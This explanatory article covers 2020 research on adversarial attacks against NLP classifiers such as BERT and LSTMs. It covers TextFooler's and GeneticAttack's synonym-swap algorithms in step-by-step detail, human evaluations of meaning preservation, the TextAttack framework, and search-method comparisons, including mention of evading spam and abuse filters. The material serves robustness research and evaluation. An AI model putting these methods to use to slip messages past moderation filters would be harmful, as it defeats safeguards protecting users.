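# Eli Lifland's early research on adversarial examples in language: TextAttack and "Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language"

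## How attacks on language models worked in 2020, and who was studying them at Virginia

Eli Lifland is best known as a forecaster of AI progress. Before that, as an undergraduate at the University of Virginia, he studied adversarial examples in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Lifland wrote all his papers on the subject with others. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that leading attacks often changed the meaning of the text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presented a software framework for building and comparing such attacks. Both papers deal with the language classifiers of their day, which later models have long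 since overtaken.

### From images to text

The idea came from image recognition. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they showed that a change too small to see could make a network misclassify a picture. They computed the change to cause the error, rather than adding random noise. The altered pictures also tended to fool other networks, even ones trained on a different set of images. In the standard illustration, from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda. After the researchers add a pattern too faint for a person to notice, the network labels the photograph a gibbon with near-total confidence.

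For images, an attacker tries to alter a picture x into a picture x̃ so that the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is tiny but the model's output is wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition, and the weakness it describes persists.

Text has no equivalent of the distance between two images, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can become slightly brighter. Any replacement is a different word, and a reader can see the difference. Image attacks also mostly follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that with discrete words there is no gradient to follow. Replacing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a slight change to one pixel never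 does that to a photograph.

Researchers therefore looked for changes that kept the text similar to the original instead of invisible changes, but they disagreed about which kind of similarity to require. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an explainer by the Virginia group, divides attacks into those that search for a text that looks like the original, usually by introducing typos ("lvoed" for "loved"), and those that search for a text with the same meaning, usually by swapping in synonyms. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that problems in adversarial machine learning are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate with today's large general-purpose models than they were with simple classifiers.

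Morris and colleagues give an example of a synonym attack in *TextAttack*. A classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative, though an English speaker would still read the second sentence as praise.

### The models under attack and the tools for measuring meaning

Researchers usually attacked two kinds of classifier. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text word by word, keeping a running memory of the earlier words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all the words together. Google first trained it on a large body of general text, and other researchers then tuned it for particular tasks. The version used in most of these experiments had 110 million parameters.

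The attacks mostly targeted models that did sentiment classification or entailment. Sentiment classifiers label reviews as positive or negative, and the test reviews came from the film site IMDB, Yelp, and a collection of single sentences called MR (Movie Reviews). Entailment models classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, the first sentence was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the second said that a runner wants to head for the finish line. The model correctly labeled the pair "entailment", but labeled it "contradiction" after the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence.

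To find synonyms automatically, an attack needs a numerical representation of meaning. A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, often 300 of them, which can be pictured as an arrow in 300-dimensional space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" end up near each other despite being opposites. Both attacks below therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues made in 2016 by adjusting existing embeddings with lists of synonyms and antonyms, so that synonyms moved closer together and antonyms further apart. Researchers still have to choose how similar two words must be to count as synonyms. John Morris of the Virginia group mentioned 0.9 and 0.95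 as candidates in a 2020 interview on Practical AI's *Attack of the C̶l̶o̶n̶e̶s̶ Text!*.

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into a vector, as an embedding does for a word. The relevant one here is Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard benchmark, so they track human judgement well but imperfectly.

### TextFooler: rank the words, then swap them

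*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only send the model texts and get back a label with a confidence score, without seeing inside the model. The attack has to limit its queries because there are so many possible texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives this number as (T + 1)^W − 1 for a text of W words with T possible substitutes each. For the five words of "Perfect performance by the actor" and 50 substitutes per word, that is about 345 million.

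TextFooler begins by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops. If F(X) is that confidence for the full text X, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w).

If deleting a word flips the label, the attack also adds the gain in confidence for the new, wrong label to the word's score. In the example, deleting "perfect" leaves "performance by the actor", which contains no praise, so "perfect" should rank highest. The attack then drops function words such as "by" and "the" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

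Next it takes the most important word and collects its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding space. It discards those that are a different part of speech, so "spotless", an adjective like "perfect", stays in. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards any whose sentence-encoder similarity falls below a threshold. It then tests the remaining sentences on the victim model. If any flip the label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. This is a greedy search, which takes the best step available and never reconsiders an earlier one. When a single swap is enough, as with "spotless", attacking the five-word sentence takes at most 56 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and up to 50 for the candidates.

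In the algorithm Jin and colleagues printed, the similarity check compares each candidate with the current, already altered text, although their prose describes a comparison with the source. A long text can therefore drift some way from the source even though each version is close to the one before.

On IMDB reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, and it used an average of 1,134 queries per review. On the much shorter MR sentences, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% but had to change 16.7% of the words.

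### GeneticAttack: breed a population of altered sentences

The older attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, also swaps synonyms and treats the model as a black box. It searches by imitating natural selection.

Its basic step is a routine called Perturb, which picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the embedding space, and finds up to eight neighbours within a set distance. A language model, which estimates how probable a word is in its context, then narrows these to the four that fit best. Perturb replaces the original word with whichever of the four most raises the victim model's confidence in the wrong label the attacker wants.

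The attack runs Perturb 60 times on the original to make a first generation of 60 altered texts. Each text's fitness is the victim's confidence in the wrong label. If the fittest text already fools the model, the attack stops. Otherwise that text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack makes 59 children to fill the other places. For each child, it draws two parents, with fitter texts more likely to be drawn, and fills each word position with the word from one parent or the other at random. It then runs Perturb on the child. The attack stops after 20 generations without success.

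Breeding is useful for longer texts, which need several changes at once. "Perfect performance by the actor" is too short to show this. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of the words in sentiment texts, which here means one word, and a single lucky call of Perturb could turn "perfect" into "spotless". In one longer negative review, the attack turned "terrible acting, terrible plot" into "horrific acting, horrific plot", replaced "kids" with "youngsters" and made two more swaps, after which the model classified the review as positive. If one parent has the first "horrific" and the other has "youngsters", a child has one chance in four of inheriting both. A greedy search has to build such combinations in a fixed order, whereas a population can try many of them in parallel.

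Alzantot and colleagues reported a 97% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB reviews and 70% against an entailment model, where the sentences averaged nine words and left little room for changes. When they applied Perturb greedily without breeding, the success rate on reviews was 52%. They showed 100 of the altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. That is fair evidence that the changes preserved the sentiment, though a reader can still recognise a bad review after some of its meaning has changed.

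### Why nobody could compare the results

The two papers used different measures, which is one reason their results were hard to compare. A reader who put them side by side in 2019 would have concluded that TextFooler was the stronger attack. Alzantot and colleagues reported attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds, while Jin and colleagues reported accuracy under attack, the share of all inputs that the model still gets right afterwards. The TextAttack explainer gives both measures for a run on 200 sentences. The model got 43 wrong before any attack, so the attack tried the other 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still got 29 of the 200 right, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

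TextFooler cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%, which converts to a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 97% for GeneticAttack. But the two attacks were run on different LSTMs. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words, while those in the TextFooler experiment averaged 215. A GeneticAttack attempt was counted as a failure if it had to change more than a fifth of the words in a text, and TextFooler had no such limit. GeneticAttack also screened candidates with a language model, while TextFooler used a sentence encoder.

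The screening matters most, because an attack with looser rules has more texts to choose from and is more likely to find one that works. Yoo and colleagues singled out the comparison between TextFooler and GeneticAttack for ignoring this. They called a 2019 attack a more severe case because its developers claimed it beat GeneticAttack, though it imposed none of GeneticAttack's conditions for preserving meaning. Readers could not tell from the published figures whether a higher success rate came from a better search or from looser rules.

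Each attack had its own code repository, and the code could differ from the paper. Jin and colleagues wrote that TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between a word and its replacement. When the Virginia group rebuilt the attack, they concluded from the released code and their own tests that the threshold was actually 0.5, which is less strict, and they noted this in a comment in TextAttack's source code. A second comment concerns the check on sentence similarity. The usual formula for angular similarity divides the angle between two sentence vectors by π, but the TextFooler code omitted the division. Its threshold of 0.5 therefore rejected any pair more than half a radian (about 29 degrees) apart, while the same threshold with the correct formula would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees. The rebuilt version also skips this check for texts of fewer than 15 words.

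Morris told Practical AI that reimplementing and comparing results in this field was "kind of a headache", especially because many of the attacks used the same parts. He estimated that more than ten papers relied on the same counter-fitted embeddings.

### The Virginia group and its 2020 papers

The group studying these attacks worked in Virginia's computer science department. Yanjun Qi is the last-named author on all three papers. She and Jack Lanchantin had already co-written an earlier attack, DeepWordBug (2018), which misspells words. Morris, who studied computer science and mathematics, graduated in 2020 and was about to join Google as an AI resident. Jin Yong Yoo, Jake Grigsby and Yangfeng Ji each co-wrote part of the work. Di Jin of MIT, who joined them for *TextAttack*, was also first author on the paper about TextFooler, an attack whose results the group was questioning.

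The ACL Anthology's page for Eli Lifland, in the main archive of NLP research, lists three papers, all of them joint work:

- *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by Morris, Lifland, Lanchantin, Ji and Qi. They posted it on 25 April 2020 and revised it on 5 October. It came out in November in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. Asterisks in the published version mark Morris and Lifland as equal contributors.
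- *TextAttack*, by Morris, Lifland, Yoo, Grigsby, Jin and Qi, published in October 2020 among EMNLP's system demonstrations. An earlier version named only Morris, Lifland, Yoo and Qi. The software itself had been open to the public since May.
- *Searching for a Search Method*, by Yoo, Morris, Lifland and Qi. They posted it on 9 September 2020, and it appeared on 20 November at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. Here the equal contributors are Yoo and Morris.

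## "Reevaluating Adversarial Examples": did the attacks keep the meaning?

TextFooler and GeneticAttack both replace words with synonyms, which should preserve a text's meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues asked human judges whether the meaning was preserved, and on average the judges did not agree that it was. The researchers then tightened TextFooler's rules until the judges mostly agreed. The original attack fooled BERT on at least 85% of the texts it tried, and the stricter version fooled it on fewer than 15%.

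### What counts as a successful attack

The group needed a definition of success that would fit any attack. Take a model F and an input x that it classifies correctly, and let x_adv be the altered text. The goal function G(F, x_adv) is true if the altered text fools the model in the intended way. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Each constraint C_i(x, x_adv) is true if the altered text meets one condition, such as keeping the meaning of the original. The attack succeeds only if

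G(F, x_adv) and C_1(x, x_adv) and … and C_n(x, x_adv)

are all true. A text that fools the model but breaks a constraint counts as a failure.

Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints into four kinds and illustrated them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
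| Grammaticality | The grammar gets no worse | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The constraints on an attack depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants to slip a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone who distributes an illegal PDF doesn't have to avoid suspicion, because the readers know about the changes and don't mind them. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct label too. An exception is the task of telling modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

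### What the judges thought

The group ran TextFooler against BERT on the IMDB, Yelp and MR review datasets, and GeneticAttack against an LSTM on IMDB. They randomly sampled 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset and collected ten judgements of each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers, who earned six cents per answer, saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The group set the threshold for preserving meaning at an average of 4 ("agree").

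TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The averages don't show which attack kept the meaning better, because the attacks targeted different models and TextFooler's average covers more datasets.

The ratings were noisy. On a typical example, only about five of the ten judges chose the most popular answer. Careless workers would pull any average towards the middle of the scale, and the group had not included easy test questions to catch them. But when the same survey was later used for more cautious changes, judges rated them about 4 on average, so they could evidently tell these from less cautious ones.

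Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, as did Mechanical Turk's ready-made questionnaire. People tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, and a synonym attack leaves most words unchanged. The "winter's day" line differs from Shakespeare's by one word in eight, so it could score well for similarity even though its meaning changed. Asking directly about meaning avoids this problem, although Morris and colleagues didn't measure how much the wording of the question changed the scores.

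"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" checked grammar with LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules. LanguageTool detected more errors after the change than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 38%. Many of the errors were ones people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. Errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328. TextFooler's part-of-speech check can miss these because "compare" and "compares" are both verbs.

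To test non-suspicion, the group showed judges an even mix of original and TextFooler-altered MR sentences and asked which were real. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 18.6% of the originals and 57% of the altered sentences as altered, so 43% of the altered sentences passed as real.

### TFAdjusted: the same search with stricter rules

The group then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's greedy search but changes its constraints. To set the word-similarity threshold, they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. They then generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the meaning survey on 100 examples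 from each. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the examples preserved the meaning. This threshold isn't directly comparable to TextFooler's, because TFAdjusted uses a different sentence encoder, based on BERT. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

The table compares the two attacks on BERT. SNLI and MNLI are entailment datasets, which the group left out of the human surveys.

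| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning score, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning score, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges' accuracy at spotting altered texts, TextFooler | – | – | 69.2% | – | – |
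| Judges' accuracy at spotting altered texts, TFAdjusted | – | – | 58.8% | – | – |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The zeros for grammatical errors follow from the design, because LanguageTool both filtered the examples and measured their grammar. The meaning scores are better evidence because they come from people, although Yelp's score ended slightly below the threshold.

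Ten randomly chosen attempts on MR illustrate what the stricter rules removed. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them. It changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens". TFAdjusted succeeded on one, where it changed "clever bits" to "clever traits".

The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. When the group removed it and kept the other two checks, the success rate rose to between 52.9% (MR) and 87.1% (IMDB). Removing only the sentence threshold gave rates between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check added less than two percentage points on any dataset. The IMDB figure is slightly higher than TextFooler's 85.0%, so the sentence threshold alone barely hindered the attack on those long reviews. A likely reason, given by Morris (2020) in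 *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, is that a single swap changes the similarity score less in a longer text.

### Training on the altered texts

Researchers also hoped that adversarial examples would be useful for training. The group attacked all 9,595 sentences in the MR training set, which produced 7,382 successful examples with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted. They added each batch to a copy of the training set and trained BERT on it for ten rounds, repeating the process with five random starting points. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Because the batches differed so much in size, it's unclear how much of the difference came from the quality of the examples and how much from their number.

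Neither batch made the model significantly harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues had also seen no benefit, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. The Virginia group found that robustness varied considerably between training runs, and suggested that Jin and colleagues might have trained only one model of each kind and got a good result by chance.

### How robust were the models?

Morris and colleagues concluded that language models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar. Their results support this for BERT, greedy synonym swapping and the thresholds they used.

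A failed attack shows only that one search found no valid change, and a genetic search under the same constraints succeeded slightly more often. The thresholds also exclude some reasonable word swaps, because the group set them from average ratings. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept, but TFAdjusted found no valid change to that review. Other kinds of change may work where synonyms fail. The group left open how well BERT would classify careful paraphrases. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) tested misspellings and missing spaces on RoBERTa, a later model built on BERT's design, and some of these changes reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

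In a larger test, *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks and filtered the results. It reported that about 90% of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous. But software removed 60–80% of the examples before any person saw them, either because they did not also fool other models or because too many words had been changed. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text, and texts were kept only if at least four annotators agreed and the majority label matched the original. This step removed 50–70% of the remaining texts.

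For TextFooler on short movie-review sentences, the filtering cut the success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%, close to TFAdjusted's 10.6% on MR. Models still did badly on the texts that survived. On those made with TextFooler, average accuracy ranged from 42% for a large version of BERT to 67% for the best model. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness because Wang and colleagues deliberately kept texts that fooled several models. The scores are compatible with the Virginia results. Valid examples were hard to find but did exist, and the same ones often worked against many models.

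### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

An altered text can lose some of its meaning and still have the same correct label. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but hardly negative, so a sentiment classifier that switches to "negative" has still made a mistake. TextFooler's low meaning scores therefore don't prove that most of its successes were false.

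Later researchers tested this by asking people to label the altered texts. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people correctly labelled 84.0% of the IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, compared with 88.0% of the originals. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 71.5%. A clumsy synonym can leave a review's sentiment unchanged, but two questions may no longer mean the same thing when "mechanical engineer" becomes "mechanised engineer".

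The largest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They used TextAttack to alter reviews with nine attacks and showed the results to 378 people. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts the wrong sentiment label, compared with about 11% of the originals. They did worst on texts from two newer attacks, which use BERT-like models to suggest replacement words, labelling only 55.4% correctly.

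TextFooler did much better. Participants labelled 85.9% of its texts correctly, which was not significantly below the 88.78% for originals. This suggests that most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment were real errors by the model, at least for the texts of up to 50 words in this study. But when asked whether its changes preserved the meaning, participants gave an average of 2.47 on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), which supports the Virginia finding about meaning.

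Evidence on suspicion is mixed. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 21.43% of the originals, close to the Virginia figures of 57% and 18.6%. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, also used MR sentences and attacked BERT, but they used a five-point scale on which 5 meant certainty that a computer had altered the text. TextFooler's texts averaged 2.24 and the originals 2.05, a difference just short of statistical significance. It is unclear why the results differ.

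### Can software check the constraints?

The Virginia group advised other researchers to base their thresholds on human judgements, and repeated the advice in TextAttack's documentation, on a page titled *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*. But an attack like TFAdjusted still depends on software to apply those thresholds. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool detected errors in only 17.7% of altered texts, while people reported newly introduced errors in 40.6%. TFAdjusted may therefore introduce errors that readers would notice, despite its score of zero.

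The similarity check can also fail, as Morris showed in a follow-up that grew out of discussions with Lifland. A typical constraint accepts a text if S(x, x_adv) ≥ ε, where S is a model that scores similarity and ε is the threshold. If S wrongly gives a high score to a text with a different meaning, the attack counts S's mistake as the classifier's. Morris called such a text a second-order adversarial example. In one case, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder scored the pair at 0.93, although the entailment model was right to change its answer.

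To measure this weakness, Morris attacked the similarity models themselves. Each attack replaced at least three words with antonyms, which would almost certainly change the meaning. It succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. Morris plotted the success rate of ordinary attacks against that of the antonym attacks at different thresholds. The area under the curve, scaled from 0 to 1, measures how well a similarity model accepts valid changes and rejects invalid ones. Across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, scored lower on all nine.

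Ordinary adversarial examples turned up more than twice as often as second-order ones, and Morris inferred from this that most reported examples may be genuine. The evidence is indirect because real attacks search for synonyms rather than antonyms.

A newer option is to use a large language model as the judge. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 alongside two human evaluators. Both GPT-4 and the humans picked the new attack's texts as the most natural more than half the time, ahead of TextFooler's. This agreement is encouraging, but a language model judging another's changes may miss the same errors the other model does. Morris had warned of much the same problem with similarity models.

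### Do attackers need to be subtle?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, objected to strict constraints on different grounds. They argued that people sending abuse or spam want to get past the filter with their message intact, and seldom care whether the text looks altered. They therefore made success, preserved meaning and few queries the main goals, and put small changes and good grammar second. They also pointed out that real attackers usually learn only whether a message got through, whereas TextFooler normally relies on the model's confidence scores. Without those scores, TextFooler's success rate ranged from 0.1% to 23.9% across ten security datasets.

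Their objection does not undermine the semantics constraint. Human judges rated how well altered abusive messages kept their harmful meaning, with a maximum score of 2. Messages altered by TextFooler scored 0.87, while those altered by a simple attack that mimicked real users' crude tricks scored 1.98. An attacker who swaps in poor synonyms may get past the filter with a message that is no longer offensive.

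The dispute is mainly about grammaticality and non-suspicion, whose importance depends on the case. Chen and colleagues accepted that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Tonni and colleagues made the same point about phishing emails and fake reviews. Chen and colleagues also accepted that well-made synonym swaps are useful for testing and training models, even if real attackers rarely use them. Morris and colleagues had allowed for such differences in their PDF example, and wrote that some settings may need fewer or looser constraints than TFAdjusted's.

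## TextAttack: building and comparing attacks from shared parts

TextAttack, the Virginia group's free Python framework, builds every attack from four interchangeable parts, so the group could turn TextFooler into TFAdjusted without rewriting the whole attack. This design also let them find out whether TextFooler's high success rate came from a better search or from looser rules.

### The four components

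TextAttack's goal function and constraints follow the definition of a successful attack in the "Reevaluating" paper. The transformation proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and the search method decides which changes to try and keep. TextAttack also uses the goal function to score how close each altered text comes to fooling the model, and this score guides the search.

The parts work together in a loop, which TextAttack's documentation describes. With TextFooler and the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor", one pass would go like this:

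1. The search method chooses the word "perfect", and the transformation returns up to 50 versions of the sentence, each with a different replacement.
2. The constraints remove invalid versions. If one replacement is "perfectly", the part-of-speech check removes it because "perfect" is an adjective.
3. The victim model classifies the remaining versions, and the goal function scores the results.
4. If a version such as "Spotless performance by the actor" changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise the search method keeps the best version and moves on to another word, until there are none left.

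The table shows TextFooler and GeneticAttack as TextAttack implements them. The last column shows TextFooler with only its goal function changed, so that it attacks a translation model.

| Component | TextFooler | GeneticAttack | TextFooler against a translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | No word of the original translation remains |
| Transformation | Swap in a neighbour from the counter-fitted embeddings | Same as TextFooler | Same as TextFooler |
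| Constraints | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Word similarity, language model, share of words changed | Same as TextFooler |
| Search method | Greedy, in order of word importance | Genetic algorithm | Same as TextFooler |

TextFooler normally ranks words using the model's confidence in the correct label, which a translation model doesn't produce. But the search can work with any score it can try to improve, and the new goal function can supply one, such as the share of words in the translation that have changed. The rest of the attack stays the same.

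The result is not necessarily a real error. If an attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless", a good translator may also choose a different word, so some change in the output is correct. It is more suspicious if every word of the translation changes after one or two synonym swaps, but a person would still have to check it.

### What the 2020 release contained

The version of TextAttack that Morris and colleagues described in October 2020 had 16 "recipes", attacks rebuilt from published papers that users could each run with a single command. Eight used the same greedy search with word ranking as TextFooler, and six swapped in synonyms from the same counter-fitted embeddings. The release also came with 82 trained models, including LSTMs and several versions of BERT, so that researchers could test different attacks on the same model.

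Two other tools used the same parts for training. One attacked a model repeatedly while it trained. The other augmented the training data, using only a transformation and some constraints to make altered copies of examples. In a test on movie reviews, augmentation helped a small neural network most when it had very few training examples. The copies can be clumsy. In a sample on the software's download page, where Morris and colleagues require a word similarity of at least 0.8, "a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema" became "a pleasantly different slice of asiatic kino".

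Many earlier programs split a text into tokens, the pieces a model reads, and discarded the original. An attack could then replace part of a word and turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack avoids this by storing each text as an AttackedText object, which keeps the original alongside a list of its words, so it can replace whole words and preserve punctuation and capitals.

Searches also waste computation because they often return to texts they have already tried. TextAttack therefore caches the model's output for each text and the results of the constraint checks. Caching alone made GeneticAttack five times faster. In a companion paper, *TextAttack: Lessons learned in designing Python frameworks for NLP*, Morris, Yoo and Qi measured the effect on 100 sentences. On average, the cache handled 736 of GeneticAttack's 1,029 queries per sentence. They thanked Lifland in the paper as a contributor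 to the software.

The companion paper also describes an early design that failed, in which TextAttack was meant to detect what kind of model a user had supplied and convert the data to suit it. The number of exceptions kept growing, so the developers replaced this design with a "model wrapper", a short piece of code that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. Any model can work with TextAttack if someone writes a wrapper for it.

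Rebuilt attacks did not always reproduce the published results. The rebuilt TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of movie-review sentences against BERT, close to the published 86.7%. The rebuilt GeneticAttack had a 73.0% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB, compared with the published 97.0%. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower rate because they tested a faster variant with a stricter language check. This variant changed 4.0% of the words on average, compared with 14.7% in the original. They used only 100 IMDB reviews because some attacks would have taken more than four days to run on 1,000.

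### Better search or looser rules?

For the "Reevaluating" paper, Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to run the genetic and greedy searches against BERT on 1,000 movie-review sentences, with the same constraints for both. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and the greedy search 91.1%. Under TFAdjusted's strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%.

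TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser rules. Tightening the rules cost each search more than 80 percentage points, while switching between searches made a difference of less than four. (The earlier figure of 86.6% for TextFooler on these reviews matches the results that Jin and colleagues published, whereas the 91.1% presumably comes from the rebuilt attack.)

The genetic search also used far more queries. Under the loose constraints it averaged 3,226 per text, against 77 for the greedy search, or about 42 times as many. Under the strict constraints it averaged 4,432 against 27, or about 164 times as many. The gap probably widened because strict constraints remove most candidates before they reach the model, so a greedy search soon runs out of options, while a genetic search keeps generating new texts until it reaches its limit.

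The smaller of the two gaps in success rate could be due to chance. For two independent samples of n texts with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for the loose constraints and 1.4 for the strict ones. The 3.9-point gap under the loose constraints is more than three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The 1.4-point gap under the strict constraints is only about one standard error.

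But both searches attacked the same sentences, so the samples were not independent. The strict rates correspond to roughly 106 successes for the greedy search and 120 for the genetic search. The genetic search's advantage would be convincing if it fooled the model on all 106 of those sentences and 14 others, but a gap of 14 would mean little if the two searches mostly succeeded on different sentences. The published totals are compatible with either case.

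### "Searching for a Search Method"

Yoo and colleagues extended this comparison to more search methods, models and datasets. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, MR sentences and SNLI sentence pairs, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. In each case they tried three sources of synonyms: the counter-fitted embeddings, the lexical database WordNet, and HowNet, which describes words by smaller units of meaning. Each source had its own constraints, with similarity thresholds of 0.9. This made 15 test conditions, and within each one every search method chose from the same set of valid texts.

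For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the number of queries in TextFooler's search grows roughly as W × T. A plain greedy search doesn't rank the words first. It tries every substitute in every position at each step and keeps the best text, so the number of queries grows as W² × T. Beam search keeps the best several texts instead of one, which multiplies the number of queries again. Particle swarm optimisation, like the genetic algorithm, works with a population of texts. It mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text in the whole population.

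The table shows some of the results for BERT with the counter-fitted embeddings. The query counts are averages for successful attacks.

| Search method | Yelp success | Yelp queries | MR success | MR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion (TextFooler) | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
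| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic algorithm (GeneticAttack) | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

The most successful methods were beam search and particle swarm. Across the 15 conditions, particle swarm's success rate was only 1.2% higher on average than beam search's, and it used about six times as many queries even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case. Beam search also changed the fewest words. On the Yelp reviews in the table, it changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.85% for TextFooler's search.

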